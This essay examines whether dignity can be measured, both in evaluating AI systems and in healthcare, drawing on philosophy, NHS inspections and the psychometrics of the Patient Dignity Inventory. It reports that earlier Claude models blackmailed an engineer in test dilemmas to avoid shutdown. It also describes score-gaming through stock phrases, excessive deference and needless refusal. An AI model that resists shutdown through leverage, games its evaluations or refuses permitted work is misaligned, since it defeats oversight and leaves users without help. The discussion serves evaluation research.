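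Even so, Pinker calls dignity only "almost" useless. People want others to see them as dignified, and hospitals should spare patients avoidable humiliations such as gowns that open at the back. Pinker writes that dignity in this precise sense is a mundane matter of thoughtfulness versus callousness. That is a large concession for AI evaluation, because the ibuprofen reply lacks this kind of thoughtfulness.

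Pinker then reduces this sense of dignity to autonomy as well, because he takes it to mean treating people as they wish to be treated. But this stretches autonomy to cover every preference, so serving coffee to a patient who wanted tea would violate it. Tests of autonomy usually check something narrower, such as whether a person had a choice and whether others respected a refusal. A hospital could pass such a test by obtaining consent for every procedure and still give patients undignified gowns.

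### The dispute over AI ethics

Rueda and colleagues make similar criticisms of dignity in AI ethics. Writers have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for older people. Sex robots might recognise the dignity of disabled people's sexual lives but also infringe the dignity of women. Rueda and colleagues think the word can help a campaign by stirring strong emotions without giving reasons. They also argue that it often stands in for something more concrete, such as autonomy, equality, non-discrimination or the avoidance of harm. Sometimes it stands in for a concern about objectification, which they define as treating a person as lacking autonomy, or dehumanisation, which they define as the loss of human presence in a practice.

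Separating these concerns can help when evaluating care robots, for example. Suppose one daughter says a washing robot protects her father's dignity, because he no longer needs a stranger to undress him. Her sister says it destroys his dignity, because nobody comes into his room any more. An evaluator could ask the father how much control he has over washing and count the visits he gets. Both daughters could be right, and a single dignity score would hide this.

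However, Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that people can also use other ethical principles to defend contradictory positions. For ImpactBench's learner, for instance, autonomy could be a reason either to leave the decision to the learner or to give the opinion the learner had asked for. So if both sides use the same word, that is a reason to define it, but not to prefer autonomy to dignity.

In *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) agree that using the word carelessly is unhelpful, but think it is easy to use precisely. They ask anyone who uses it to say which type of dignity they mean, and whether they are concerned with the designers' actions or the users' experience. The two can differ. For example, a company might copy features that made customers in one country feel respected, but customers in another might conclude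 that nobody had thought about their needs.

They also ask researchers to use validated measures and cite Pirson and colleagues' scale and Wein and colleagues' five items. Naming the type of dignity is easy, but finding a validated measure is harder. Wein and colleagues tested their items on encounters with people, so an evaluator would need new evidence before relying on them for conversations with an AI system.

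Lamberton and colleagues oppose replacing dignity with values such as autonomy and equality because they regard these as components of dignity that cannot individually represent the whole. A system designed only for autonomy might neglect equity, and one designed only for equality might leave people without freedom. This is a good argument against measuring one component alone, but it is weaker against Rueda and colleagues, who ask for the most concrete argument in each case rather than a single replacement for dignity.

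Their other argument relies on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, that the responses available for controlling a system must be as complex as the system. They write that an AI system, unlike a stapler, calls for a concept as complex as dignity. But even if the law applies to ethical concepts, ten specific measures could provide as much variety as one complicated concept. Lamberton and colleagues' proposal to measure dignity and its possible components separately, and study how they are related, is more useful for evaluators.

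Rueda and colleagues also ask whether a concept with Western and Christian roots can serve a global ethics of AI. Green, in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* (2025), replies that every idea comes from somewhere. The word "ethics" comes from ancient Greece and "artificial intelligence" from 1950s America, yet Rueda and colleagues use both without objecting to their origins. Green adds that dignity spread because people elsewhere found it useful. This convincingly answers the objection about origins. But Rueda and colleagues also point out that cultures interpret dignity differently, and a word can spread without meaning the same thing everywhere.

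Green also argues that the critics mistake a political word for a philosophical one. Human rights law relies on dignity to help prevent atrocities, and anyone who wants to remove it should first show that a replacement works better. This is a good reason to keep the word in treaties and constitutions, but a weaker reason to use it in a benchmark, because governments can agree to respect dignity without agreeing on how to score it, while raters need instructions for scoring it.

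### Whether other measures would catch everything

Suppose an evaluator takes Macklin's advice and replaces dignity with measures of accuracy, privacy, autonomy and fairness. If nothing is lost, these measures should detect everything people would have called a violation of dignity.

A case from Virginia gives the advice some support. The Los Angeles Times' *Anesthesiologist’s mocking of sedated patient proves to be a $500,000 mistake* (2015) reports that a man having a colonoscopy in 2013 set his phone to record the doctor's instructions and accidentally recorded the procedure too. While he was sedated, his doctor and anaesthesiologist mocked him, laughed at his fear of needles and disclosed private information about his health. CBS News' *Patient sues anesthesiologist who mocked him while sedated* adds that they told an assistant to lie to him and joked about giving him a false diagnosis.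 Fierce Healthcare's *Anesthesiologist must pay $500K for insulting man under sedation* reports that they did deliberately misdiagnose him. The jury awarded him $100,000 for defamation, $200,000 for malpractice and $200,000 in punitive damages, so it could punish the staff without a separate category for dignity.

But the staff did several things wrong. In a hypothetical version of the case, they tell no lies, record no false diagnosis and reveal nothing that the others in the room don't already know. They only laugh at the man for ten minutes, and he wakes up and thanks them. The table compares the real case, this version and the ibuprofen reply, assuming that the AI system keeps the conversation private.

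| Measure | Would it detect the real case? | Would it detect mockery alone? | Would it detect the ibuprofen reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, because of the false diagnosis | No | No, the advice is correct |
| Privacy | Yes, because of the disclosure | No | No |
| Autonomy | Yes, if the lies affected his decisions | No, he lost no choice | No, every option stays open |
| Fairness | Only if staff treated other patients better | Only if staff treated other patients better | Only if the system talks down to some groups more than others |

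Pointing out that the man never consented to mockery doesn't rescue autonomy as an explanation, because he never consented to a conversation about football either, and few people would object if the staff had talked about that. Explaining why his consent matters in one case and not the other requires saying what is wrong with mockery. Macklin could more plausibly call the mockery an abusive practice, or a failure to respect the man as a person. That may be correct, but the evaluator would still need a way to detect this kind of disrespect, and none of the four measures provides one.

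Self-report would also fail, because the man would have had nothing to report. QuIS would not count the mockery either, since it covers only interactions the patient is aware of. Killmister tentatively suggests that a person's interest in not being humiliated continues during sleep or a coma, and even after death. An AI system could violate that interest in text the user never sees. For example, it might send the engineer's question to a pharmacist with the note "Elderly, probably confused, keep it simple". An evaluator who read only the replies to the engineer would miss the note.

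A fairness measure comes closest to detecting what is wrong with the ibuprofen reply. An evaluator could send each of several hundred questions twice, once as a 74-year-old and once as a 34-year-old. Suppose the system talks down to the user in 30% of its replies to the older user and 10% of its replies to the younger one. That gap would be evidence of discrimination, but the evaluator would have to measure condescension to calculate it. The developer could also satisfy the fairness measure by raising the rate for younger users to 30%, which would insult more people.

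An evaluator therefore needs at least one more measure, for condescension and contempt. BioEdge's *‘Human dignity’ is not ‘useless’* describes a later account by Barclay, in which people have dignity when others follow social norms for treating them as equals in status. Barclay agrees with Macklin that intrinsic dignity is a useless concept, but argues that respecting people's autonomy is not the same as treating them as equals. Staff who laugh at a sedated patient treat him as an inferior, and so does a system that congratulates a retired engineer for asking a question. Barclay also thinks that people who are regularly treated as inferiors are more vulnerable to abuse, which is a practical reason to look for condescension even when it seems minor. Raters would still need examples to distinguish condescension from ordinary explanation, because a doctor can explain blood pressure to a patient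 without implying superiority.

With this extra measure, the evaluator might not need the word "dignity" to score either case. But an example in the magazine Dumbo Feather suggests the list would still be incomplete. In it, Steve's family serves his meals in a bowl on the floor, with newspaper laid out. He is happy, he comes to no harm, and his family acts out of love. A rater looking for contempt might find none, yet most people would say the family does not treat Steve with dignity. The evaluator could add an item about treating adults like pets, but would need some idea of dignity, or of equal status, to see that the item belonged on the list.

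Lamberton and colleagues propose measuring dignity as well as its components, which can help evaluators find such gaps. Suppose 500 people talk to an AI system, and the specific measures flag 60 of the conversations. Of the other 440 users, 11 say that the system did not treat them with dignity. The evaluator reads those 11 conversations and finds that in seven, a relative joined in and the system began to discuss the user in the third person. The evaluator can then add an item for that behaviour. The method would not detect contempt that users never see, and some of the 11 may simply have disliked being corrected. But if further tests with different users and raters led to no new items, Macklin's claim would be true of that set of measures, and the evaluator could drop the general question about dignity.

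## Box-ticking and the view that dignity should not be scored

Some people who value dignity would object to adding items to a list like this. They would say that the seven users the system discussed in the third person needed its attention, and that an item about third-person wording only gives developers a pronoun to look for. In their view, treating people with dignity means attending to one person in one situation. A checklist has the same questions for everyone, and whoever fills it in starts attending to the record instead of the person.

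### Why the ethics of care resists scores

The ethics of care, which began in feminist thought in the early 1980s, is also concerned with carers' power over the people who depend on them. Leget applies it to patients who say they have lost their dignity. Some mean that they can no longer live at home, some that their minds are failing, and others that their lives have lost their meaning.

Leget thinks a carer has to listen without predefined categories to find out what a particular patient means. He sees fitting a patient's experience into the professional's own framework as a subtle use of power, and listening with an open mind as already a way of respecting the patient. Adding the missing items on communication to the PDI would not meet this objection, because a nurse who handed over the longer form would still have decided in advance what was worth asking. Chochinov's group could reply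 that the form is supposed to start a conversation, and that a shy patient may find it easier to circle a 4 than to raise the subject.

Nursing research supports the claim that dignity depends on particulars. According to *The particularity of dignity*, a study of end-of-life care, people make dignity concrete by engaging with someone's most important values, which differ from person to person. The participants in *Living and dying in dignity among older migrants* often spoke of control and of not being spoken over. But they rarely thought of autonomy as independence from others, and they worked it out within family ties and moral obligations. An item such as "the patient made the decision alone" could penalise a hospital for respecting a woman's wish to decide with her daughter.

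*Relational–temporal dignity at the end of life* adds that staffing, bureaucratic pressure and digital workflows can support or undermine dignity. A nurse with twenty patients who gets a low mark for abruptness is being blamed for the rota. Similarly, if a hospital instructed its AI assistant to end every conversation after three exchanges, the model would lose marks on a benchmark because of the hospital's decision.

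Leget does not accept every report of lost dignity at face value. A man who thinks he is Napoleon may complain that nobody gives him the honours he deserves, but other people don't have to agree. Leget offers three questions for reflection instead of a score. What does dignity mean to this patient? How good are the patient's relations with professionals, with family and friends, and with anyone the patient cares for? What position does society give to the patient and to groups the patient belongs to, such as older people? Looking after a person, a pet or even a plant can sustain someone's self-esteem, which the second question takes into account and most questionnaires leave out.

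These questions work well on the ibuprofen reply because they would bring out what an average of five survey ratings would not show: the engineer's pride in technical understanding, the slight in recommending a son or daughter's help, and the common assumption that 74-year-olds are easily confused.

But an outsider can do little to check the answers. A hospital that neglects its patients can also claim to treat each of them as an individual, and written reflections do not easily show whether a ward has improved since last year. Some researchers wanted a firmer approach. *Dignity in the care of older people* (2008) says the literature is as likely to confuse nurses as to help them, and asks how to operationalize dignity.

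### Dignity as an official standard in England

England's health service is a good place to look for box-ticking, because officials there have made dignity an inspection standard, a survey question and a legal duty. A national dignity campaign began in 2006, and by 2011 more than 30,000 people had signed up as "dignity champions", according to Dignity in Care's *Dignity Board response to CQC dignity and nutrition report* (2011). The sign-ups show that many people cared about dignity, but not how patients were treated on the wards. In the same statement, the board lamented that some hospitals still failed to meet legal standards.

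In 2008 the charity Help the Aged called for compulsory monitoring. Dignity in Care's *Help the Aged Report* describes nine measures of dignity that older people had identified as essential and that the charity wanted to add to the national standards for healthcare. The Picker Institute, which specialises in patients' experience, did the research. Its researchers, Helen Magee, Suzanne Parsons and Janet Askham, remarked that it is easier to make pronouncements about dignity than to ensure dignified care, and Manthorpe, in *Research Realities*, thought this especially true for anyone who has to measure dignity. Help the Aged reached the opposite conclusion to the ethics of care, and thought that pronouncements would change little until somebody held hospitals to account.

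The national standards already mentioned dignity, but they only required each NHS trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, to have systems to ensure that staff treated patients with dignity and respect. Trusts largely assessed themselves. A trust could therefore meet the standard with a policy document and a training course.

The failures at Stafford Hospital between 2005 and 2009 showed how much such assurances could differ from the care patients received. The public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust, led by the barrister Robert Francis, reported in 2013. Staff had left patients in soiled sheets for long periods, put water out of their reach and failed to help people who could not feed themselves. Francis concluded that the trust's board had put waiting-time targets, its finances and its bid for greater independence ahead of acceptable care. He also found that the methods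 for checking compliance did not focus on how a service affected patients.

The inquiry documented box-ticking, and its evidence is much stronger than staff complaints about paperwork because it could compare official assurances with detailed testimony about the wards. However, the targets that displaced care concerned waiting times and money, so the inquiry does not show that scoring dignity made anyone treat patients worse. Help the Aged could have argued that dignity suffered because no outsider was measuring it properly.

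Numbers also helped to expose what was happening. High death rates among emergency patients led the regulator at the time to investigate the trust in 2008, after managers had attributed the figures to errors in coding patients' records. Relatives had also been campaigning, and they described neglect that could not be seen in the death rates.

### What inspectors found on the wards

England's present regulator, the Care Quality Commission, tested dignity more directly. In 2011 its inspectors made unannounced visits to 100 hospitals, accompanied on each visit by a practising nurse and someone who had used care services. *CQC calls for action to improve care for older people* (2011) reports that 45 hospitals met the standards for both dignity and nutrition, 35 met both but needed to improve, and 20 failed at least one. At hospitals that failed on dignity, staff spoke to patients condescendingly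 or dismissively, left call bells out of reach and did not close curtains properly.

The commission's chair, Jo Williams, blamed a focus on "the unit of work, rather than the person". Care ethicists make almost the same complaint, but Williams led an organisation that inspects hospitals against standards. Williams did not conclude that staff should stop keeping records, since a patient's safety can depend on what they have eaten and which medicines they have taken.

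The Care Quality Commission's *Time to listen* (2013) quotes a remark from a second round of inspections, in 2012, among its examples of disrespect. A member of staff was helping a patient who kept falling asleep over a meal, and a colleague called across, "I think you've got a lost cause there." A form with a question about whether the patient had received help with eating would have shown a yes but not the remark, which the inspectors noticed because they were in the room.

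The same inspections found something close to box-ticking in how hospitals fed patients. All but one of the 50 hospitals used a formal tool to identify patients at risk of malnutrition. Yet five did not give patients enough help to eat and drink, mainly because staff did not use the tool properly or did not know what basic support patients needed.

But hospitals with good care also tended to keep good records. Their staff asked patients how they wanted to be addressed, wrote down their preferences and updated their care plans. In one of the worse hospitals, staff were supposed to monitor how much a patient drank, but completed the chart on only three of six days. Records can also help staff attend to the person, because a night nurse who has never met a patient can hardly respect their preferences unless someone has written them down.

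Some poor care improved after inspectors exposed it. When they returned to the Alexandra Hospital in Worcestershire, it met the standards it had previously failed. At Sandwell General Hospital, they found that a patient on one ward who had been incontinent was left unwashed for an hour and a half despite asking for help. The trust closed the ward and opened two specialist stroke units in its place. When inspectors returned to a third trust, James Paget, they still found serious problems, and the commission issued a formal warning. These cases don't show that a score alone improves care, since the regulator could also prosecute hospitals or restrict their services.

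The national figures are much less useful. The share of hospitals that met the standard for respecting and involving patients fell from 88% of 100 hospitals in 2011 to 82% of 50 in 2012, which the commission called a deterioration. But the second sample included mental health trusts and hospitals that had caused concern the year before. Even if both samples had been random, the margin of error on the six-point difference would have been about 12 points either way. Of nine hospitals that inspectors visited in both years, seven had improved or continued to meet the standards, though the inspectors went to different wards the second time.

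### The current law and the inpatient survey

Regulations from 2014 require care providers to treat everyone who uses their services with dignity and respect, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Patient experience*. Officials also publish *Patient-Led Assessments of the Care Environment (PLACE), 2025* (2026), for which teams made up of at least half members of the public judge how well hospitals support privacy and dignity, among other things. These assessments focus on the environment, so a ward with good privacy curtains could do well even if its staff treated patients with contempt.

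In a national survey of hospital patients, the share who felt that staff had always treated them with respect and dignity rose from 78% in 2009 to 81% in 2019. The survey's methods changed in 2020, so later results cannot be compared with these. The share fell from 85% in 2020 to 82.2% in 2024, according to the Care Quality Commission's *Adult inpatient survey 2024* (2025).

The figures have not risen sharply, as they probably would have if hospitals had learned to game the question. Patients answer after they leave, so a hospital has less control over the figures than over its own paperwork. There is also little sign that the legal duty transformed care. Among people who used community mental health services, the share who felt that staff always treated them with respect and dignity fell from 74% in 2014 to 69% in 2022.

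Hospitals have some freedom in how they present the results. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals announced in *National survey shows improvements in patient experience at DBTH* that 99% of its 2025 survey respondents said staff had treated them with dignity and respect. This probably counts people who answered "sometimes" as well as those who answered "always". Nationally, 2.2% of patients in 2024 said that staff had not treated them with respect and dignity, so the same answers could give a headline figure of either 82% or 98%, depending on whether "sometimes" is counted.

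A high average can also look reassuring. Oxford University Hospitals' *Patients continue to rate care highly in latest inpatient survey* (2026) reports a score of 9.1 out of 10 for respect and dignity. The national answers for 2024 would average 9.0 if "always" earned ten points, "sometimes" five and "no" none, even though more than one patient in six did not answer "always".

The survey also has the usual problem of missing answers. Picker's *NHS hospital patients report improvements in communication and involvement* puts the 2025 response rate at 38%, with 58,139 people taking part. Patients living with frailty reported worse than average experiences in every area analysed. If they were also less likely to respond, the overall results would be too favourable. Still, the regulator learned from the survey that these patients fared worse, which it could not have learned from a hospital's assurance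 that everyone is treated as an individual.

### How a developer could game a dignity score

Nurses have limited time, so filling in a form may take them away from a patient. Scoring the transcript of an AI system's conversation afterwards takes nothing away from the conversation. The danger for AI comes from training, because a developer can repeatedly adjust a system until its score goes up.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials rely on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

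Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies from an AI system contain the phrase "I respect your choice". Careful raters judge 160 of those 200 replies respectful (80%), along with 400 of the other 800 (50%). The phrase is therefore a fairly useful sign of respect, and an evaluator starts to score systems by how often they use it. The developer then trains the system to include the phrase in every reply and changes nothing else. The score rises from 20% to 100%, but the number of respectful replies is still 560. The phrase also no longer helps to identify respectful replies, because every reply now contains it.

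Stock phrases are the easiest way to game a score, but a developer could raise one in other ways, perhaps without intending to.

| What training encourages | A reply that might score well | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases of respect | "I value your experience", followed by the same childish account of blood pressure | The respect that the phrase promises |
| Excessive deference | "That is entirely your decision", when the engineer proposes doubling the dose | A warning about the danger |
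| Needless refusal | "It would be presumptuous of me to advise you on medicines" | An answer to a simple question |

A system can raise its dignity score by deferring to users if the judge mistakes disagreement for disrespect, and users may enjoy the deference too. If a benchmark only counts faults, a system can also raise its score by refusing requests. It could then score better on dignity while treating people who need help with less respect, because it would be useless to them.

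An evaluator can make box-ticking harder by also scoring accuracy and helpfulness, so that empty or dangerous replies lose marks on those measures. Keeping some test conversations secret, as Huang and colleagues did, also helps.

### Training on the test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented a similar problem with tests of much worse behaviour. In fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to prevent this. They measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests that gave it the chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

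Their most obvious approach was to train the model on dilemmas that resembled the tests, using only examples in which the AI behaved well. They then tried examples in which it also gave good ethical reasons. For comparison, they used conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. The table gives amounts of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Approximate size | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
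|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind, but more of them | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test greatly improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that the researchers had kept out of the training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after this kind of training, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

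Training on the advice conversations produced the same test result with about 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model also did best on the separate audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

These tests concerned blackmail and sabotage, so they are only indirect evidence about dignity, but condescension could easily follow the same pattern. A developer might train a system on hundreds of health questions from older users until it no longer talked down to them, and find that it still talked down to people who made spelling mistakes. Training it on advice about how to help an ageing parent without taking over might do more to reduce condescension.

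Care ethicists could take some encouragement from this, since the model learned less from examples of correct conduct than from examples that included good reasons. But Kutasov and colleagues discovered the difference by scoring the models. If they had scored the models only on those three tests, they would have thought the narrow training had worked, and without any scores they might not have noticed that it had failed. Their results are a reason to keep scoring, but with some tests kept out of training.

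### Structured reflection without a score

Developers could also discuss dignity systematically without giving it a number. Lorenn Ruster and colleagues designed the Dignity Lens for this purpose. *The Dignity Lens* (2025) presents it as a framework for reflecting on how technologies affect relationships, intended for developers who find the many theories of responsible AI overwhelming.

The Centre for Public Impact's *Applying a dignity lens to government AI ethics instruments* describes an earlier version, based on an analysis of Hicks's book on dignity. It distinguishes protective roles, which prevent and remedy violations, from proactive roles, which promote dignity. For the hospital's AI assistant, prevention would mean not telling the woman's employer about her incontinence. A remedy might be a simple way for her to complain and have someone contact the employer. Before writing the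 email, the assistant could promote her dignity by asking how much she wanted to share.

*Looking at government AI Ethics instruments through a dignity lens* (2021), from the ANU School of Cybernetics, applied the lens to official documents on AI ethics and found that governments concentrated on protecting citizens from violations and did less to promote dignity. This shows that the lens can help people notice a gap in a policy, but not that using it has changed how any AI system treats its users.

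*Designing for dignity* (Moore, 2026) proposes a similar approach called Dignity-Centered Design. It has five principles and covers the individual, relational and systemic dimensions of dignity. The systemic dimension could help with problems that are missed when replies are scored one at a time, such as a hospital cutting every conversation short. Moore also draws on the Dignity Index and includes a "Dignity Spectrum" for assessing design choices. Placing choices along a spectrum is a rough kind of measurement, so the approach is not a complete alternative to scoring.

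Moore applies the framework to healthcare AI to support reflective practice, which shows how designers might use it but not whether it would benefit patients. No published comparison appears to show that teams using either framework built a more respectful product than teams that did not. Both frameworks are recent, so the lack of evidence does not suggest that they fail.

Reflection can also turn into box-ticking. If a hospital bought only systems whose developers had completed a dignity review, a developer could hold a two-hour workshop, file the minutes and release the system unchanged. The hospital would then learn as little from the review about how its patients were treated as officials learned from the Mid Staffordshire trust's assurances.

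A fair trial of either framework would need some way to compare the products. For example, twenty teams could each build a health assistant, with ten teams chosen at random to use the Dignity Lens. Raters who did not know which teams had used it could then read conversations from all twenty assistants and describe or score how each treated its users. The teams would not see the raters' criteria until the trial was over, so they could not train their systems to meet them.

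## Whether a dignity score measures one thing, and the right thing

Raters in such a trial could score each assistant for courtesy, privacy and several other qualities, and the organisers would probably want to add up the scores to make the assistants easier to compare. A total means little unless the items measure the same thing and cover everything important about it. Most of the evidence on whether dignity items meet these two conditions comes from the PDI, which researchers have translated into many languages.

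### What Cronbach's alpha can show

Researchers often justify a total by reporting Cronbach's alpha. Its standardized form, which treats every item as equally variable, needs only the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between pairs of items, *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For 25 items with an average correlation of 0.35, alpha is 8.75 / 9.4, or about 0.93, the same as for the original PDI. That correlation is modest, since two items correlated at 0.35 share only about 12% of their variation. Alpha is high largely because the questionnaire is long; five items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.73.

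Because the formula uses only the average correlation, alpha cannot show whether the items form one group or several. Suppose a questionnaire has 12 items about bodily problems and 13 about disrespect. Items in the same group correlate at 0.73, but items in different groups do not correlate at all. Of the 300 pairs, 144 are within a group, so the average correlation is 144 × 0.73 / 300, or 0.35, and alpha is again 0.93. The total would combine two unrelated problems, and nobody could tell from a high score which one the patient had.

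Some researchers nevertheless present alpha as evidence of validity. Buchok and colleagues say the PDI has "high validity" and cite its alpha and the correlation between patients' total scores on two occasions, but both figures measure reliability. In their study of disabled patients, Tang and colleagues likewise report two reliability figures and then state that the PDI has good reliability and validity.

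### How many factors the PDI has

Factor analysis is a better test of whether items belong together because it looks for groups of items instead of averaging over all of them. Chochinov and colleagues found five factors in the original PDI, but most researchers who translated it found fewer. *Assessment of patients' dignity in cancer care* (2014) reports that the five factors did not reappear in the German version. The table's Spanish results come from *Spanish Version of the Patient Dignity Inventory* (2015), and its Mandarin results come from Li and colleagues. Natarajan, Lo and colleagues tested patients in Hong Kong for *The Validation of the Chinese (Cantonese) Version of the Patient Dignity Inventory* (2023). Donato, Chiba and colleagues tested patients in São Paulo for *Validity and reliability of the Brazilian version of the Patient Dignity Inventory* (2021).

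| Version | Patients | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 253 in palliative care | 5 |
| Italian, 2012 | 266 cancer outpatients at less advanced stages | 1 |
| Italian, 2017 | 194 cancer outpatients, half with metastatic disease | 3 |
| Italian, 2018 | 127 cancer patients in hospices | 5 |
| German | 112 cancer inpatients | 4 |
| Spanish | 124 with advanced cancer | 3 |
| Mandarin | 125 cancer inpatients at all stages | 4 |
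| Cantonese | 97 cancer inpatients in palliative care | 4 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 135 outpatients in palliative care, about two-thirds with cancer | 3 |

Language cannot be the whole explanation, because the Italian version alone has produced one, three and five factors. The researchers who found one factor suggested that Italians had their own ways of conserving dignity and that the patients in their study were less ill. Grassi, Costantini and colleagues (2017) used the same translation in *Dignity and Psychosocial-Related Variables in Advanced and Nonadvanced Cancer Patients* and found three. Their patients with advanced and less advanced cancer had similar scores, so they doubted that the stage of the disease explained the different number of factors. Alpha was 0.96 in both studies, which confirms that it shows little about the number of factors.

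The two Italian results also differ less than they appear to. The three factors that Grassi and colleagues found correlate with one another at 0.65 to 0.74, so an analyst could reasonably call them either three kinds of distress or three aspects of the same distress.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it accounts for, with 1 equal to the variation of a single item. A common rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since a weaker factor explains less than a single item does. In Li and colleagues' data, the first five eigenvalues were 11.68, 2.45, 2.12, 1.36 and 0.99. The rule gives four factors, but it would have given five if the last value had been 0.02 higher.

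Parallel analysis is a stricter method. The researcher generates many sets of random answers from the same number of imaginary patients and keeps only the factors that are stronger than the random ones. In Li and colleagues' study, the fourth eigenvalue was below 1.64 in 95% of the random data sets. It was 1.36 in the real data, so the analysis supports three factors, although they wrote that it supported four.

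Another form of parallel analysis might have agreed with them. In *Development and Initial Validation of the Exercise Behavioral Inconsistency Scale (ExBIS)*, one form found three factors in the same answers where another found four. *Psychometric evaluation of the Bangla-Translated Rotter's Internal-External Scale*, on a questionnaire about how much control people feel they have over events, reports that parallel analysis indicated two factors, while two other methods indicated one.

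Small samples make this problem worse. Li and colleagues recruited 125 patients because a rule of thumb requires five patients per item. According to *Psychosocial risk factors for impaired health-related quality of life*, a study of kidney donors, such rules perform poorly, and it matters more whether each item clearly belongs to one factor. In Hong Kong, Natarajan and colleagues had fewer than four patients per item and placed five items under more than one factor. One of these, "Not being treated with respect or understanding by others", fell about equally under the existential distress and support factors.

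The items about other people's conduct are especially unstable because so few patients report problems on them. In Li and colleagues' sample, the average rating for "not feeling supported by my health care providers" was 1.09, where 1 is the lowest rating. Across 125 patients, that is a total of about 11 points above the minimum, so at most 11 patients reported any problem. If three or four of them had answered differently, the correlations could have changed considerably.

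Method and sample size could therefore account for much of the variation between versions, so the table is weak evidence that Italians, Germans and Canadians understand dignity differently. Differences in the patients' illness may also explain some of the variation. Bovero, Sedghi and colleagues (2018), in *Dignity in cancer patients with a life expectancy of a few weeks*, found five factors among hospice patients, with labels similar to the original ones, and Chochinov's patients were also near the end of life. But there were only four factors among palliative patients in Hong Kong and three among those in São Paulo. Researchers would have to use one method on large samples of similar patients in each language to separate these explanations.

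Li and colleagues compared six versions and found that some groupings persisted in all of them. The three items about support from family, support from staff and respectful treatment always fell under the same factor, and the two items about needing help with daily tasks and bodily functions also stayed together. In the Mandarin version, the factors containing these two groups correlated at only 0.16, so a nurse who knew how much help a patient needed with washing would learn almost nothing about whether the patient felt supported.

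There is also evidence for a single dimension. The first factor in the Mandarin data accounts for 47% of all variation, nearly five times as much as the second. Ferretti, Pozza and colleagues (2019), in *Gender invariance of dignity in non-terminal elderly patients with chronic diseases*, gave the PDI to 421 older people in Italy and found that a model with one dimension fitted well. But this was after they saw where the model fitted badly and let some pairs of items correlate for reasons other than dignity, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it would have been at the first attempt.

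Lam and colleagues judged the PDI's structure acceptable in their review. That judgment is fair for individual studies, most of which found factors that make sense. But a hospital that wants separate scores for different kinds of distress would still not know whether to calculate three, four or five of them.

### Whether the total measures dignity

Even if all 25 items measured one thing, it might not be dignity. A measure of lost personal dignity should correlate strongly with low self-esteem. In the Mandarin study, PDI totals correlated with self-esteem at only −0.30, but with depression at 0.54 and with demoralization, a state of hopelessness and loss of meaning, at 0.58. The Spanish version correlated at 0.79 with a scale of anxiety and depression.

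These figures suggest that the PDI total measures general distress at least as much as a damaged sense of worth. The weak correlation with self-esteem does not prove that the questionnaire fails, because self-esteem may change slowly, while the PDI asks about the last few days.

### What the PDI leaves out

A total can also mislead by leaving something out. Albers and colleagues tested the PDI's coverage among members of two Dutch organisations with opposing views on the end of life. Members of Right to Die-NL had signed advance directives, 95% of which requested euthanasia. Members of the Dutch Patient Association had signed a "wish to live" statement that asked for good care and refused euthanasia. Nearly all of the second group were religious, compared with just over a third of the first.

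The researchers split each group at random. In one half, 1,865 Right to Die-NL members and 539 people with a wish-to-live statement wrote down how they would define dignity and what would affect it in the last phase of their lives. In the other half, 1,947 members and 590 people with a statement rated how much each of 21 items could affect their dignity, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The items came from the PDI's 22-item prototype, minus "thinking how life might end", which the researchers had dropped because people in a pilot study did not think it would influence their dignity.

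| Item | Right to Die-NL: rated 4 or 5 | Wish to live: rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling a burden to others | 74% | 50% |
| Not managing bodily functions independently | 73% | 41% |
| Not being able to think clearly | 73% | 53% |
| Not having control over one's life | 67% | 38% |
| Not being treated with respect or understanding | 52% | 57% |
| Not feeling supported by one's community | 43% | 48% |
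| Not having a meaningful spiritual life | 33% | 41% |
| Not being able to carry out important roles | 29% | 19% |
| Not having made a lasting contribution | 23% | 21% |
| Changes in physical appearance | 12% | 18% |

Respectful treatment ranked first of the 21 items among people with a wish-to-live statement, but ninth among members of Right to Die-NL, who put independence and control well ahead of it. The two groups chose opposite sides in the euthanasia debate, so most people in the Netherlands probably differ less from one another.

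The written answers seldom mentioned changes in appearance, important roles or a lasting contribution either. They also rarely mentioned "not being able to mentally fight", yet when Right to Die-NL members saw it on the list, 61% thought it would matter a lot or very much. People can evidently recognise a concern they would not have thought of themselves, so questionnaire developers have reason to use both written answers and a list.

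The two subjects missing from the items were communication and care. In the written answers, people mentioned communication both as a way to make their wishes known and as a social activity. Care included being looked after at home, having few strangers as carers, and receiving warm and suitable treatment. The researchers started with the PDI's own categories and had to add one for care. They knew the questionnaire, so they were more likely to see its items in the answers than to overlook them, which makes the gap more convincing. The final PDI has an extra item about support from healthcare providers but still none about communication.

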